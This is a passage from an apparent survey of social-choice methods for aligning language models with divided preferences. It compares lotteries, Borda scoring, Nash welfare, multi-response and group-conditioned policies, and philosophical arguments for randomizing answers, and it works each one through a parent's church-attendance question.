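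A KL penalty softens this. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes, NLHF in practice keeps the policy close to a reference model. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes the result as a fixed point where each response's win rate against the policy replaces its reward in the usual exponential formula. If A and B are the only responses and the reference is uniform, A's win rate is always 0.01 higher than B's, so the odds of A are $e^{0.01/\beta}$. A appears 52.5 percent of the time when β is 0.1, 73 percent when β is 0.01 and almost always when β is 0.001. How often the minority gets its answer therefore depends heavily on β, which is a training setting.

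Maximal lotteries can also be unstable when they do randomize. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that a small change in the mix of people can greatly change the lottery's probabilities, even if no majority changes sides. For example, suppose each majority in the color cycle is only 51 to 49, which still gives each color a probability of 1/3. If one percent of people switch from preferring blue to preferring red, red's margin over blue doubles. In a three-way cycle, each color's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so green rises to 1/2, while blue and red both fall to 1/4, even though red gained support.

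### Random dictatorship

A *random dictatorship* picks one person at random and gives the response that person ranks first, so each response's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. With equal groups, it chooses A and B with probability 1/2 each, as maximin does.

The two rules give different lotteries when the groups differ in size. If 90 percent of parents belong to group 1, random dictatorship gives A 90 percent of the time, while maximin still gives A 50 percent of the time. The average parent then expects a reward of 0.82 under random dictatorship and 0.5 under maximin, compared with 0.9 if the model always gives A. A parent in group 2 expects 0.1, 0.5 and 0 in the same three cases. Someone who thinks each person should have equal influence will prefer random dictatorship, while someone who wants equal prospects for each group will prefer maximin.

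Random dictatorship ignores everything below a person's first choice. Nobody ranks C first, so C never appears, even if it is worth 0.99 to everyone. In that case, two equal groups would each expect 0.5 when they could have 0.99 for certain, which violates ex ante Pareto. Each realized response is guaranteed to be somebody's favorite, but it may be everyone else's last choice.

### Approximating proportionality from comparisons

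Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, set out four requirements for a rule that turns people's rankings into a lottery:

- *Monotonicity*: moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone ranks y above z, y is at least as probable as z.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: a response's probability is at least α times the share of people who rank it first. The fraction α can depend on the rankings but must be above 0.
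- *Population-bounded manipulability*: a group with a share w of the population can't use false reports to raise its favorite's probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants sum to 1.

Random dictatorship meets all four, with α equal to 1. RLHF without a KL penalty and maximal lotteries both fail the last two. For example, suppose three groups are almost equal in size, the first is slightly the largest, and each group is indifferent between the other two's favorites. The maximal lottery always gives the first group's favorite. If the third group pretends to prefer the second group's favorite to the first group's, it creates a majority cycle and raises its own favorite's probability from 0 to nearly 1.

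A developer who has only pairwise comparisons can't implement random dictatorship, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. Kim and colleagues give an example with responses 1, 2 and 3. In one population, a third of people rank them 1, 2, 3, a third 2, 1, 3, and a third 3, 1, 2. In another, two thirds rank them 1, 2, 3 and one third 3, 2, 1. In both populations, two thirds of people prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two thirds prefer 2 to 3. But random dictatorship gives the three responses probabilities of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the first population and (2/3, 0, 1/3) in the second.

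Their method uses an upper limit on each group's size. People who rank a response first choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the response's worst result:

$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the example above, the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Every response gets at least three quarters of its proportional share in either population. With two responses, the method is exactly proportional, so a 51 to 49 split gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A group with a share w of the population can't raise its favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by lying about its ranking.

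In the church example with equal groups, every comparison is a tie, so A, B and C each get a probability of 1/3. Half the parents rank A first, so A gets only two thirds of its proportional share. This is exactly the limit that Kim and colleagues prove: with M responses, no method can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share. Every comparison would also be a tie if half the parents ranked C first and half ranked it last, so the method has to allow for that possibility. The error happens to help here, because C appears a third of the time, which gives an expected minimum of 0.13, compared with 0 under random dictatorship.

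Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. When preferences split 51 to 49, a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner gives the minority's choice zero probability. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter s and multiply each u_i by $e^{s u_i}$ before rescaling. At s = 0, the method is unchanged. As s grows, it approaches a deterministic rule that picks a Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

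The first test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF beat a film chosen uniformly at random 77.8 percent of the time and NLHF 77.1 percent, but both gave some people's favorite film a probability of 0. With s = 0, the new method won only 59.9 percent of the time, but every film got on average at least 49 percent of its proportional share.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and compared the result with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one task, 1,000 simulated people had favorite colors. In the other two, GPT-4.1 simulated an 80 percent majority and a 20 percent minority who wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The table shows win rates against the original model and the lowest ratio of any response's probability to its proportional share.

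| Task | Win rate: s = 0, DPO | Lowest ratio: s = 0, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Colors | 0.616, 0.857 | 0.088, 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.761, 0.770 | 0.143, 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840, 0.848 | 0.501, 0.379 |

The method improved proportionality in all three tasks, but the results were far from proportional. At least one color appeared at about 9 percent of the rate proportional to its support, and the improvement in the expertise task was tiny. In the last two tasks, GPT-4.1 judged which group each response suited, which added noise.

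### How much welfare a random dictator can lose

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies random dictatorship because it is *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The paper also proves that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. Welfare here is the total gain over picking between two responses at random, averaged over all the questions users ask.

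A simplified version of their construction has two equally common questions, one about church and one about school, and two groups of equal size. Group 1 wants strict advice on both questions, and group 2 wants lenient advice on both. Each group gains the amount in the table when it gets the advice it wants and loses the same amount when it doesn't.

| | Church | School |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
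| Group 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The best policy is strict about church and lenient about school. Under this trade, each group wins the question it cares slightly more about and has a net gain of 0.2, for a total of 0.4. A dictator from either group has no reason to trade and would decide both questions in that group's favor. That group would gain 2 and the other would lose 2, for a total of 0.

The full proof covers any number of people and any odds of choosing each person as dictator. It makes the groups' shared interest tiny compared with what they disagree about. The lost fraction is large partly because little welfare was achievable, only 0.4 in this example. But the loss can also be large in absolute terms. Suppose an answer raises the welfare of 99 people by 1 each and lowers one other person's by 200. A random dictatorship gives that answer 99 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues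 describe the worst case as a clash between a small group with strong preferences and a large majority with weak ones.

This pattern did not appear in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the highest possible total welfare, and it lost less when majorities were larger. On the language model data, which came from 2,387 annotators, random dictatorship, RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare each left some people worse off than random choice would have. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of expected welfare removed these harms but lowered average welfare.

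The same work shows that one stochastic model can match the lottery's expected welfare for every person, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each possible dictator. Ordinary RLHF can produce such a model if annotators always choose the response they prefer and each annotator's share of the labels is the same on every question. Kim and colleagues find that RLHF is deterministic at a 51 to 49 split because they assume that the policy maximizes the learned reward with no KL penalty. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead assume that the policy chooses between two responses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which a KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference would produce.

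### The ex ante core

The *ex ante core* applies proportionality to every possible coalition of people and counts how much they value each response. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, by Blair and Larson, uses it to write statements for people who disagree. Let U_i(p) be person i's expected utility from lottery p, and let n be the number of people. A coalition S *blocks* p if some other lottery p′ satisfies

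$$\frac{|S|}{n}\, U_i(p') \ge U_i(p) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

with strict inequality for at least one member. A coalition with 20 percent of the people thus controls 20 percent of the probability, and it blocks p if it could use that share to do better than p does for it. A lottery is in the core if no coalition blocks it.

In the church example with equal groups, either group could put its half of the probability on its favorite answer and get an expected utility of 0.5. Only the fair coin gives both groups that much, so it is the only lottery in the core. If group 1 has 80 percent of the parents, the only lottery in the core chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, which is also the lottery that random dictatorship produces.

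Unlike random dictatorship, lotteries in the core can include a good compromise. Suppose C is worth 0.6 to both groups and group 1 still has 80 percent of the parents. Choosing A or C with equal probability gives group 1 an expected reward of 0.8 and group 2 an expected reward of 0.3. Random dictatorship gives them 0.8 and 0.2, so the coalition of all parents blocks random dictatorship.

To find a lottery in the core, Blair and Larson maximize Nash welfare, the product of people's expected utilities, which is equivalent to maximizing

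$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log U_i(p)$$

If p* is the best lottery, no small move toward another lottery p′ can raise this sum. Taking the derivative gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{U_i(p')}{U_i(p^*)} \le n$$

A coalition S that blocked p* would need a ratio of at least n/|S| for each of its |S| members and a ratio above n/|S| for at least one of them. Its members' ratios alone would add up to more than n, which is impossible. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant doesn't affect this argument, so the core doesn't require a common unit of utility across people, though it still requires a meaningful zero.

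A language model can sample from this lottery one token at a time. After the text s, it chooses token a with probability

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\text{probability of statements that begin with } s \text{ and then } a}{\text{probability of statements that begin with } s}$$

This reproduces p* exactly. For a fair coin flip between A and B, the model would assign probability 1/2 to each response's token at the first position where the two differ, and every later token would be determined.

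There are too many possible statements to compare them all, so Blair and Larson suggest choosing among blocks of several tokens. The guarantee then covers only the statements that the blocks allow, and they prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large if the blocks exclude statements that everyone likes.

A test of the guarantee used simulated people and a small tree, with three tokens to choose from at each of four steps. For every coalition, the test calculated the largest factor by which the coalition could raise all its members' expected utilities using only its share of the probability. For the Nash-welfare policy, the largest factor stayed at 1 however polarized the preferences were, so no coalition could block it. As polarization increased, the policy with the highest total utility became very easy to block, and a uniform random policy became steadily easier to block.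 The core guarantees little about the statement the model writes. A lottery in the core can still produce a statement that suits one side and fails the other. It can't produce a statement that everyone likes less than some alternative, because the coalition of all people could block the lottery by moving that statement's probability to the alternative.

### One statement for everyone

When people need a single consensus statement, Blair and Larson set the core aside and maximize the utility of the least satisfied person, because they think the statement should be acceptable to everyone. This moves them from judging prospects to judging the response itself.

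In their experiments, a person's utility for a statement increased with the probability of Llama 3.1 8B generating it when given that person's opinion. They compared methods by *perplexity*, which is lower when a statement is more predictable to the model, and recorded the highest perplexity among the people. The table shows averages over three topics.

| Method | Worst person's perplexity |
|---|---|
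| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial statements at each step | 2.87 |
| Lookahead, which checks continuations up to four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete samples | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with prompted models | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The Habermas Machine drafts statements for a group and revises them after criticism and voting. The comparison favors search, because beam search selects partial statements by the same measure used to rank the methods. The original Habermas Machine also used a different language model, whose wording may be less predictable under Llama.

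The measure is only a rough guide to what people want. When 42 people rated statements about abortion, the model's scores correlated with their ratings. The correlation was higher when the model was given more of each person's opinion, but it was still fairly low. However, in a separate check, telling the model that it was morning mainly changed the probability it gave to "pancakes" or "spaghetti" in a sentence about a meal, so the scores do respond to the relevant words.

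### The rules side by side

The last two columns of the table show the results of applying each rule to the church example with a 51 to 49 split and a compromise worth 0.4.

| Rule | Promise in expectation | Promise for each response | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over expected reward | Highest possible expected reward for the worst-off group | No other response is better for everyone | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 |
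| Maximal lottery | Wins at least half of comparisons with any other lottery | No other response is better for everyone, and it is the Condorcet winner if there is one | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | Each response appears in proportion to its first-choice support | It is somebody's favorite | 0.51, 0.49, 0 | 0 |
| Kim and colleagues' method, s = 0 | Each response gets at least a fraction of its proportional share | No other response is better for everyone | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.13 |
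| Nash-welfare lottery | No coalition can do better with its share of the probability | No other response is better for everyone | 0.51, 0.49, 0 | 0 |
| Egalitarian search, if it finds the best response | None beyond the promise for each response | Highest possible reward for the least satisfied person | 0, 0, 1 | 0.4 |

If C were worth 0.6, maximin and the Nash-welfare lottery would also give C every time. The maximal lottery, random dictatorship and Kim and colleagues' method would keep the same probabilities, because they use only rankings, which would not change.

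## Serving groups without a lottery

The coin flip gives each group a chance of a good answer. A developer can sometimes guarantee both groups something instead, by writing a compromise, showing several answers at once, or giving each group its own answer.

### Compromise responses and the Borda rule

Developers who use RLHF may end up with a compromise without intending to, because Bradley–Terry rewards follow the Borda rule, which tends to favor broadly acceptable responses. A response's *Borda score* is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative z:

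$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

Halpern and colleagues consider an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score. The Bradley–Terry fit is best when it predicts each response's average share of wins correctly:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right] = B(y)$$

The left-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward. Kim and colleagues point out that without a KL penalty, the trained policy always gives the response with the highest Borda score.

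The score depends on which responses annotators compare. With only A, B and C and two equal groups, every comparison splits evenly, so all three score 1/2. Adding response D, a rambling version of C worth 0.3 to each group, raises C's score to 2/3 because everyone prefers C to D. A and B stay at 1/2, and D gets 1/3. C's fitted reward is then about 0.53 higher than A's and B's. With a uniform reference and a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the trained policy gives C about 99 percent of the time.

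Ten near-copies of D would raise C's score to 11/12. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity a particular problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The number of paraphrases among the candidates depends largely on how the developer samples responses, and is weak evidence of what people want.

C can also overtake a majority's favorite. If 51 percent of parents belong to group 1, A is the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score is only 0.51, while C's is 2/3. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this among the failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda rule. But many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model, a step they usually regard as removing noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head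 majorities they win. A would then come first, and parents would get the majority's answer instead of the compromise, C.

A common objection to the Borda rule is that it favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The church example supports this, because the scores depend only on rankings and would be the same if C were worth 0.02 and D 0.01. Training would then select an answer that is almost useless to everyone.

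A compromise can be specific, though. The model could suggest that the teenager come to church on major holidays and stay home otherwise. This gives the parent something to act on, and it might be worth more than 0.4 to each group. A developer can also search for better single responses, as Blair and Larson do for consensus statements.

The value of c below which the coin is better depends on how one judges fairness. The cutoff is 0.5 for expected rewards and 0.25 for realized responses scored by square-root equivalents. Someone who considers only the worst-off group in each response would accept a compromise worth 0.1, but this is hard to defend because it lowers each group's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.1 and guarantees each group barely more than it would get by losing the coin flip.

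### Several viewpoints in one response

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguished three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as some population would. Under *steerable pluralism*, it can answer from a particular perspective when asked. Under *Overton pluralism*, it presents all the reasonable answers together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views the public finds acceptable. When the groups are equal in size, the coin flip is distributionally pluralistic, and a response that contains both A and B is Overton pluralistic.

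The combined response explains how to keep church as a household rule and how to let the teenager stay home, and the parent follows whichever advice she prefers. C also mentions both views, but it doesn't give enough detail to carry out either. If the unwanted half doesn't lower the parent's reward, the combined response is worth 1 to each group, so it beats both the coin and C by every measure. If it lowers her reward by d, both groups still have a higher expected reward than with the coin as long as d is below 0.5.

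The loss d includes the time it takes to read a longer answer. It could be large for a parent who objects to seeing the other view presented as equally reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window can create false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has. They also note that Overton pluralism requires long responses, so it doesn't suit questions that need a very short answer.

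Chat training had moved some models toward Overton pluralism by 2024. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 questions about controversial topics, sampling five responses per question from each. The chat version's responses were more alike and about eleven times as long. Most of the original model's responses took one side, while most of the chat version's presented both.

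Presenting two sides doesn't guarantee that people will recognize their own views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans to give opinions on contested questions, vote on one another's statements and rate how well responses from eight models represented them. They used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders rated the response at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models, which are now old, covered about 39 percent of viewpoints on average. All eight models' responses together covered 69 percent.

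The same work gives some support to the objection about blandness. Raters in another study tended to see models that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted. A generic centrist answer can look neutral because it leaves out minority views. However, the correlation was moderate (−0.41) and based on only seven models.

Developers can also train a model directly to cover a range of viewpoints. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) started with lists of viewpoints on social situations, written by a language model and reviewed by people. They rewarded a model for covering the viewpoints on the list and, with a fifth of the weight, for keeping its own viewpoints distinct. Each viewpoint in a response could match only one on the list, so a vague sentence couldn't count several times. Without the reward for distinctness,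 responses kept getting longer during training, which the researchers attribute to the model padding its answers to increase coverage.

They tested the results with an automated check of whether responses expressed the viewpoints in held-out lists, and with an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, scored by an AI judge.

| Model | Passed the check on held-out lists | Benchmark coverage |
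|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several viewpoints | 26% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 78% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several viewpoints | 52% | 0.44 |

Training helped the small model on both tests, but its large lead over GPT-5.4 disappeared on questions from a different source. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their lists may lean toward the values of majority groups. This could matter a lot for fairness between groups, because a model earns no reward for covering a view the list omits.

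There is still little research on this approach. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) sorted 29 papers into 38 entries by the kind of pluralism studied and the people used as a reference. Only four entries concerned Overton pluralism, and none measured coverage separately for countries or subgroups.

### Several responses to choose from

A model can also generate several separate responses and let the user pick one. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies how well this can work by comparing a policy that gives k responses with a rival policy that gives one. The first policy is *(k, f(k))-robustly aligned* if, for every prompt and every rival, a random user has a probability of at least f(k) of liking one of the k responses at least as much as the rival's. A family of policies, one for each k, achieves *asymptotic universal alignment*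 if f(k) approaches 1 as k grows.

Cai and Zheng prove that the best rate anyone can guarantee is

$$f(k) = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit one response, and a player wins if a random user strictly prefers their response to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone draws from the same policy and nobody can gain by switching. By symmetry, each player then wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). A player who switches to any other response can't do better, so with probability at least k/(k + 1), the user likes at least one of the other k players' draws at least as much as that response.

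No method can guarantee more, because if users chose among responses at random, they would pick the rival's response with probability 1/(k + 1), whatever the other k responses were.

For one response, the guarantee is 1/2, the same as for Nash learning from human feedback. Extra draws help only if they can differ. When parents split 51 to 49 between A and B, Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives A, so even after 100 draws, 49 percent of parents would still prefer B. To achieve the best rate with k responses, a policy must sometimes give every response that more than 1/(k + 1) of users rank first. With four responses, this includes the favorite of any group with more than 20 percent of users.

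In the church example, two independent flips of the coin produce A twice with probability 1/4, B twice with probability 1/4, and one of each with probability 1/2. Each group therefore gets its favorite answer at least once with probability 3/4, and both groups do with probability 1/2.

| What the parent sees | Chance that a given group is served | Chance that both groups are served |
|---|---|---|
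| One draw | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two draws | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Three draws | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Five draws | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| A and B together | 1 | 1 |

If parents always pick the better answer, the last column is also the expected minimum reward. Two draws score 0.5 on this measure and the compromise C scores 0.4, so two draws are better even for someone who judges each set of responses by its worst-off group. Showing A and B together is better still, because two independent draws give the same answer twice half the time.

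Cai and Zheng nonetheless focus on independent draws, because training a model to choose a whole set of responses is unusual and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with k. This is a good reason when nobody knows which answers people want. But in the church example, the developer knows that two answers are enough, so she can ask for both.

A policy designed for several responses can be worse when users see only one. The guarantee for a single draw from a policy designed for k responses is 1/(k + 1), which is 1/5 when k is 4. Users may not want to read several responses. Software could choose for them, but it would need information about each user's preferences and could choose wrongly. Cai and Zheng's results are theoretical, and they haven't yet tested the method on language models.

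### A different answer for each group

If a model knows which group a parent belongs to, it can give A to group 1 and B to group 2. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses essentially this example, with two equally common types of user who value two responses at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any fixed lottery gives users an average reward of 0.5, because any gain for one type is an equal loss for the other. A *group-conditioned policy*, which may use a different lottery for each group, can give every user a reward of 1.

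Brodkey and colleagues measure how well a policy serves a group by its *distortion*:

$$\text{Distortion}_g(\pi) = \frac{\text{group } g\text{'s average reward under its own best fixed lottery}}{\text{group } g\text{'s average reward under } \pi}$$

A distortion of 1 means that the policy does as well as the best single lottery for that group. Unlike maximin, this standard compares each group's outcome with the best it could have had, so multiplying all of a group's rewards by the same number doesn't change its distortion.

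Training separately for each group is simple if nobody belongs to more than one. But a parent may be over fifty, live in a rural area and have three children, and she can get only one lottery. Training separately for every combination of groups would leave little data for each, because K groups can overlap in up to 2^K ways. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one lottery per group and give each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for her groups. After each comparison, they update the lotteries and weights of all the user's groups.

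With enough comparisons, the upper limit on every group's distortion approaches

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\eta}+1}{e^{\eta}-1}$$

where η is again how sharply choices respond to differences in reward. The limit is about 1.31 when η is 2 and about 5 when η is 10. It gets worse as choices become more consistent, because someone who always picks the better response reveals nothing about how much better it is. No method can guarantee a lower limit in the worst case, in which group labels carry no information about preferences. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that the policy is free to choose, the group's distortion instead approaches 1.

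The first test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Of the six overlapping groups, one was everyone, and the other five were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group.

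| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-conditioned policy | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method without group labels | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the group's best lottery would give it 28 percent more reward than it got. The group labels account for most of the improvement, since the same method did much worse without them. However, choosing a coffee uniformly at random did almost as well as the group-conditioned policy. The two methods that learned one lottery for everybody raised average reward but left several subgroups worse off than a random coffee would have. Random choice did badly on the sky question because two of the six answers were wrong.

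The group-conditioned policies in these tests were still stochastic. A KL limit kept them close to the uniform lottery, so they couldn't always give a group its favorite answer. The tests show that group labels can improve a lottery, but giving each group its favorite with certainty, as in the two-type example, also requires a policy that can drop the other answers.

### When the model has the wrong label or none

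The method assumes that the developer knows which groups each user belongs to during training and use. Brodkey and colleagues suggest this information could come from custom instructions, settings or a model's memory of earlier conversations. These sources can be wrong. If a model mislabels a share e of each group in the church example, each group's average reward is 1 − e, which is higher than under the coin flip if e is below 0.5.

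However, the model may make more errors for one group than for the other. If it recognizes 95 percent of group 1 but only 40 percent of group 2, group 2 averages 0.4 and would do better with the coin. Errors may also persist, so that a parent whose account carries the wrong label gets the wrong answer every time she asks, while a new coin flip each time would sometimes give her the right one.

When the model has no label for a user's group, it can flip a coin between A and B or give a response that contains both. If it correctly identifies half of each group and flips a coin for the rest, each group's expected welfare is 0.75.

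Demographic labels are a risky substitute for knowing what someone wants, since members of a group can differ widely. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using the labels instead to define and check reference groups. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model toward a broad group can stereotype its members. Narrower groups may fit people better, but they leave fewer respondents to learn from. In Brodkey and colleagues' analysis, the error for a group is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of members sampled, so halving the error takes about four times as many members.

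Developers also need to check each group separately. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another prefer the same option. A model that reverses these figures still produces the correct overall split of 50–50, even though it is badly wrong about both groups.

Privacy is another drawback. The label in the church example describes a religious attitude, which a parent may not want a company to infer or store. The model could instead ask her whether she sees attendance as a family duty or as the teenager's own choice. This takes an extra message, but she decides what to reveal, and the model can use her reply only in that conversation.

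Even a correct label can narrow the views people hear. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model's answers can vary across users while each user hears only agreement. If every parent in group 1 gets A and every parent in group 2 gets B, the model's answers match the population, but no parent learns why others disagree. The rewards in the church example don't count this as a loss, because they measure only how well a response suits each group. A developer who thinks this loss matters could have the model give each parent the answer that suits her, followed by a short account of the other view.

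Finally, people in different groups sometimes have to share a response. A mother and father who disagree about church may read the answer together, so the model can't tailor it to one of them. A response with both A and B would still give each parent useful advice. But if a school asks an AI agent to set one attendance rule for its chapel service, the agent can't carry out both answers. It has to choose one side's rule, pick one at random, or find a compromise.

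## Whether it is acceptable to randomize model behavior across users

A developer who wants a model to flip a coin between A and B needs a reason she could give to the parents who lose. One argument treats the model's answer like a kidney that two patients need and only one can have. It has four premises:

- *Equal claims*: both groups have equally strong claims to an answer that suits them.
- *Conflict*: no response that the model can give satisfies both claims.
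- *No sorting*: the model can't tell which group a user belongs to, or shouldn't use that information.
- *Fair chance*: if the model can't meet a claim, an equal chance of meeting it partly satisfies the claim.

If all four are true, flipping the coin is fairer than always giving A.

### Claims and lotteries

The *fair chance* premise comes from John Broome, who argued in *Selecting people randomly* (1984) that utilitarianism can't adequately explain when fairness requires a random choice. His own explanation starts from *claims*. A person has a claim to something if others owe it to her, not merely if it would be good for her to have it. Needs, rights and debts of gratitude can all create claims. Broome takes fairness to mean satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal treatment.

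On this theory, fairness depends only on how people fare compared with one another. Piller argues in *Treating Broome Fairly* that if two patients have equal claims to one kidney, it is therefore perfectly fair to withhold it from both. But this wastes the kidney, and the benefit of saving a life outweighs the loss of fairness. Tossing a coin gives the patients an equal chance, though only one gets the kidney. Giving it to one of them without a coin toss treats them unequally in both chance and outcome.

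Broome wrote that a lottery gives each candidate a "surrogate satisfaction". Some philosophers took this to mean that a chance of a kidney substitutes for the kidney, and objected that it doesn't. Piller argues that Broome instead meant that the lottery partly satisfies the demand for fairness but does nothing for the loser's claim. The *fair chance* premise is more defensible on this reading. A parent who gets the wrong answer has been treated equally in one sense, but has received nothing she had a claim to.

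Broome's theory gives the coin less support once the compromise response, C, is available. C is perfectly fair because it treats equal claims equally, giving each group 0.4. Refusing to answer is also perfectly fair, since it gives both groups 0. The coin is only partly fair. A developer can therefore cite Broome for preferring the coin to always giving A, but if she prefers the coin to C, her reason must be that each group expects 0.5 instead of 0.4. She then has to decide whether that gain is worth the loss of fairness. Piller describes children who would rather miss a family outing than see a sibling win the toss over where to go, and thinks Broome's theory gives some support to their preference.

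### Four test questions

The argument gives different results for different kinds of questions.

| Question | Equal claims? | Conflict? | No sorting? | Does a fair chance help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should this reply use bullet points or prose? | Hardly claims at all | Yes | No, a setting is enough | A little |
| How should I vote on rent control? | Yes, to a fair hearing | No | Yes, inferring politics is intrusive | No |
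| Do vaccines cause autism? | Yes, to the truth | No | Irrelevant | No |
| Should I have more chemotherapy? | Yes, and strong ones | Rarely | No, the model should ask | Very little |

A user may prefer answers in prose, but she probably isn't entitled to them. Randomizing the format is acceptable mainly because little is at stake, and a user who minds can change a setting.

The political question depends on what people have a claim to, which Piller notes Broome's theory leaves open. If voters had a claim to hear their own side's conclusion, their claims would conflict, and a lottery might be appropriate. It is more plausible that they have a claim to a fair account of the arguments, which one response can give everybody. A model that urged half its users to vote yes and the other half to vote no would be balanced across the population but would give every user one-sided advice.

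A group that wants to hear that vaccines cause autism has the same claim to an accurate answer as a group that doesn't, and the same response satisfies both. Its preference gives it no claim to a false answer. Piller imagines a lecturer who marks essays by throwing dice. She treats her students alike, so she is fair by Broome's standard, but she wrongs them all by ignoring their claim to proper marking. Piller calls this unjust but not unfair. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, thinks fairness itself requires satisfying claims. On either view, giving all users the same chance of a bad answer doesn't justify giving one.

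A lottery isn't a good way to handle factual uncertainty either. If the evidence makes one answer 70 percent likely, the model can give every user that answer along with its probability. If it instead draws an answer at those odds and states it without mentioning the uncertainty, about 30 percent of users get a less likely answer.

Randomizing is harder to defend for the medical question because it involves the strongest claims. A model can ask whether the patient cares more about living longer or about comfort, or explain what each choice involves. A doctor who could ask or explain but tossed a coin instead would be negligent.

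The church question is similar, with less at stake. In an ordinary chat, the model can ask the parent what she thinks or give her both A and B. The premises fit the school chapel case better. Everyone there has to share one attendance rule, so knowing who belongs to which group doesn't remove the conflict.

### Whether a model's answers are scarce

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to software that helps allocate jobs, welfare benefits and medical treatment. Such software usually scores the candidates and picks those at the top. Jain and colleagues object that this ignores weaker claims completely, and that because the scores are uncertain, a deterministic rule can repeatedly make the same mistakes about the same people.

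These mistakes add up when many organizations use similar software. Jain and colleagues measure the problem by the *systemic exclusion rate*, the share of people whom every decision maker rejects. Suppose four employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all use the same ranking, 75 percent of applicants get no interview. If each employer runs its own lottery with equal odds, about 32 percent (0.75⁴) get none.

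A full lottery would ignore useful information that a partial lottery can use. One partial version gives half the places to the candidates with the highest scores and fills the rest by lottery from the next group down, with better odds for higher scores. In simulations with a bell-shaped distribution of claims and places for a quarter of the candidates, this version lowered expected utility by about 2 percent. With a loss of that size, partial lotteries could reduce systemic exclusion by more than 20 percent when there were at least three decision makers.

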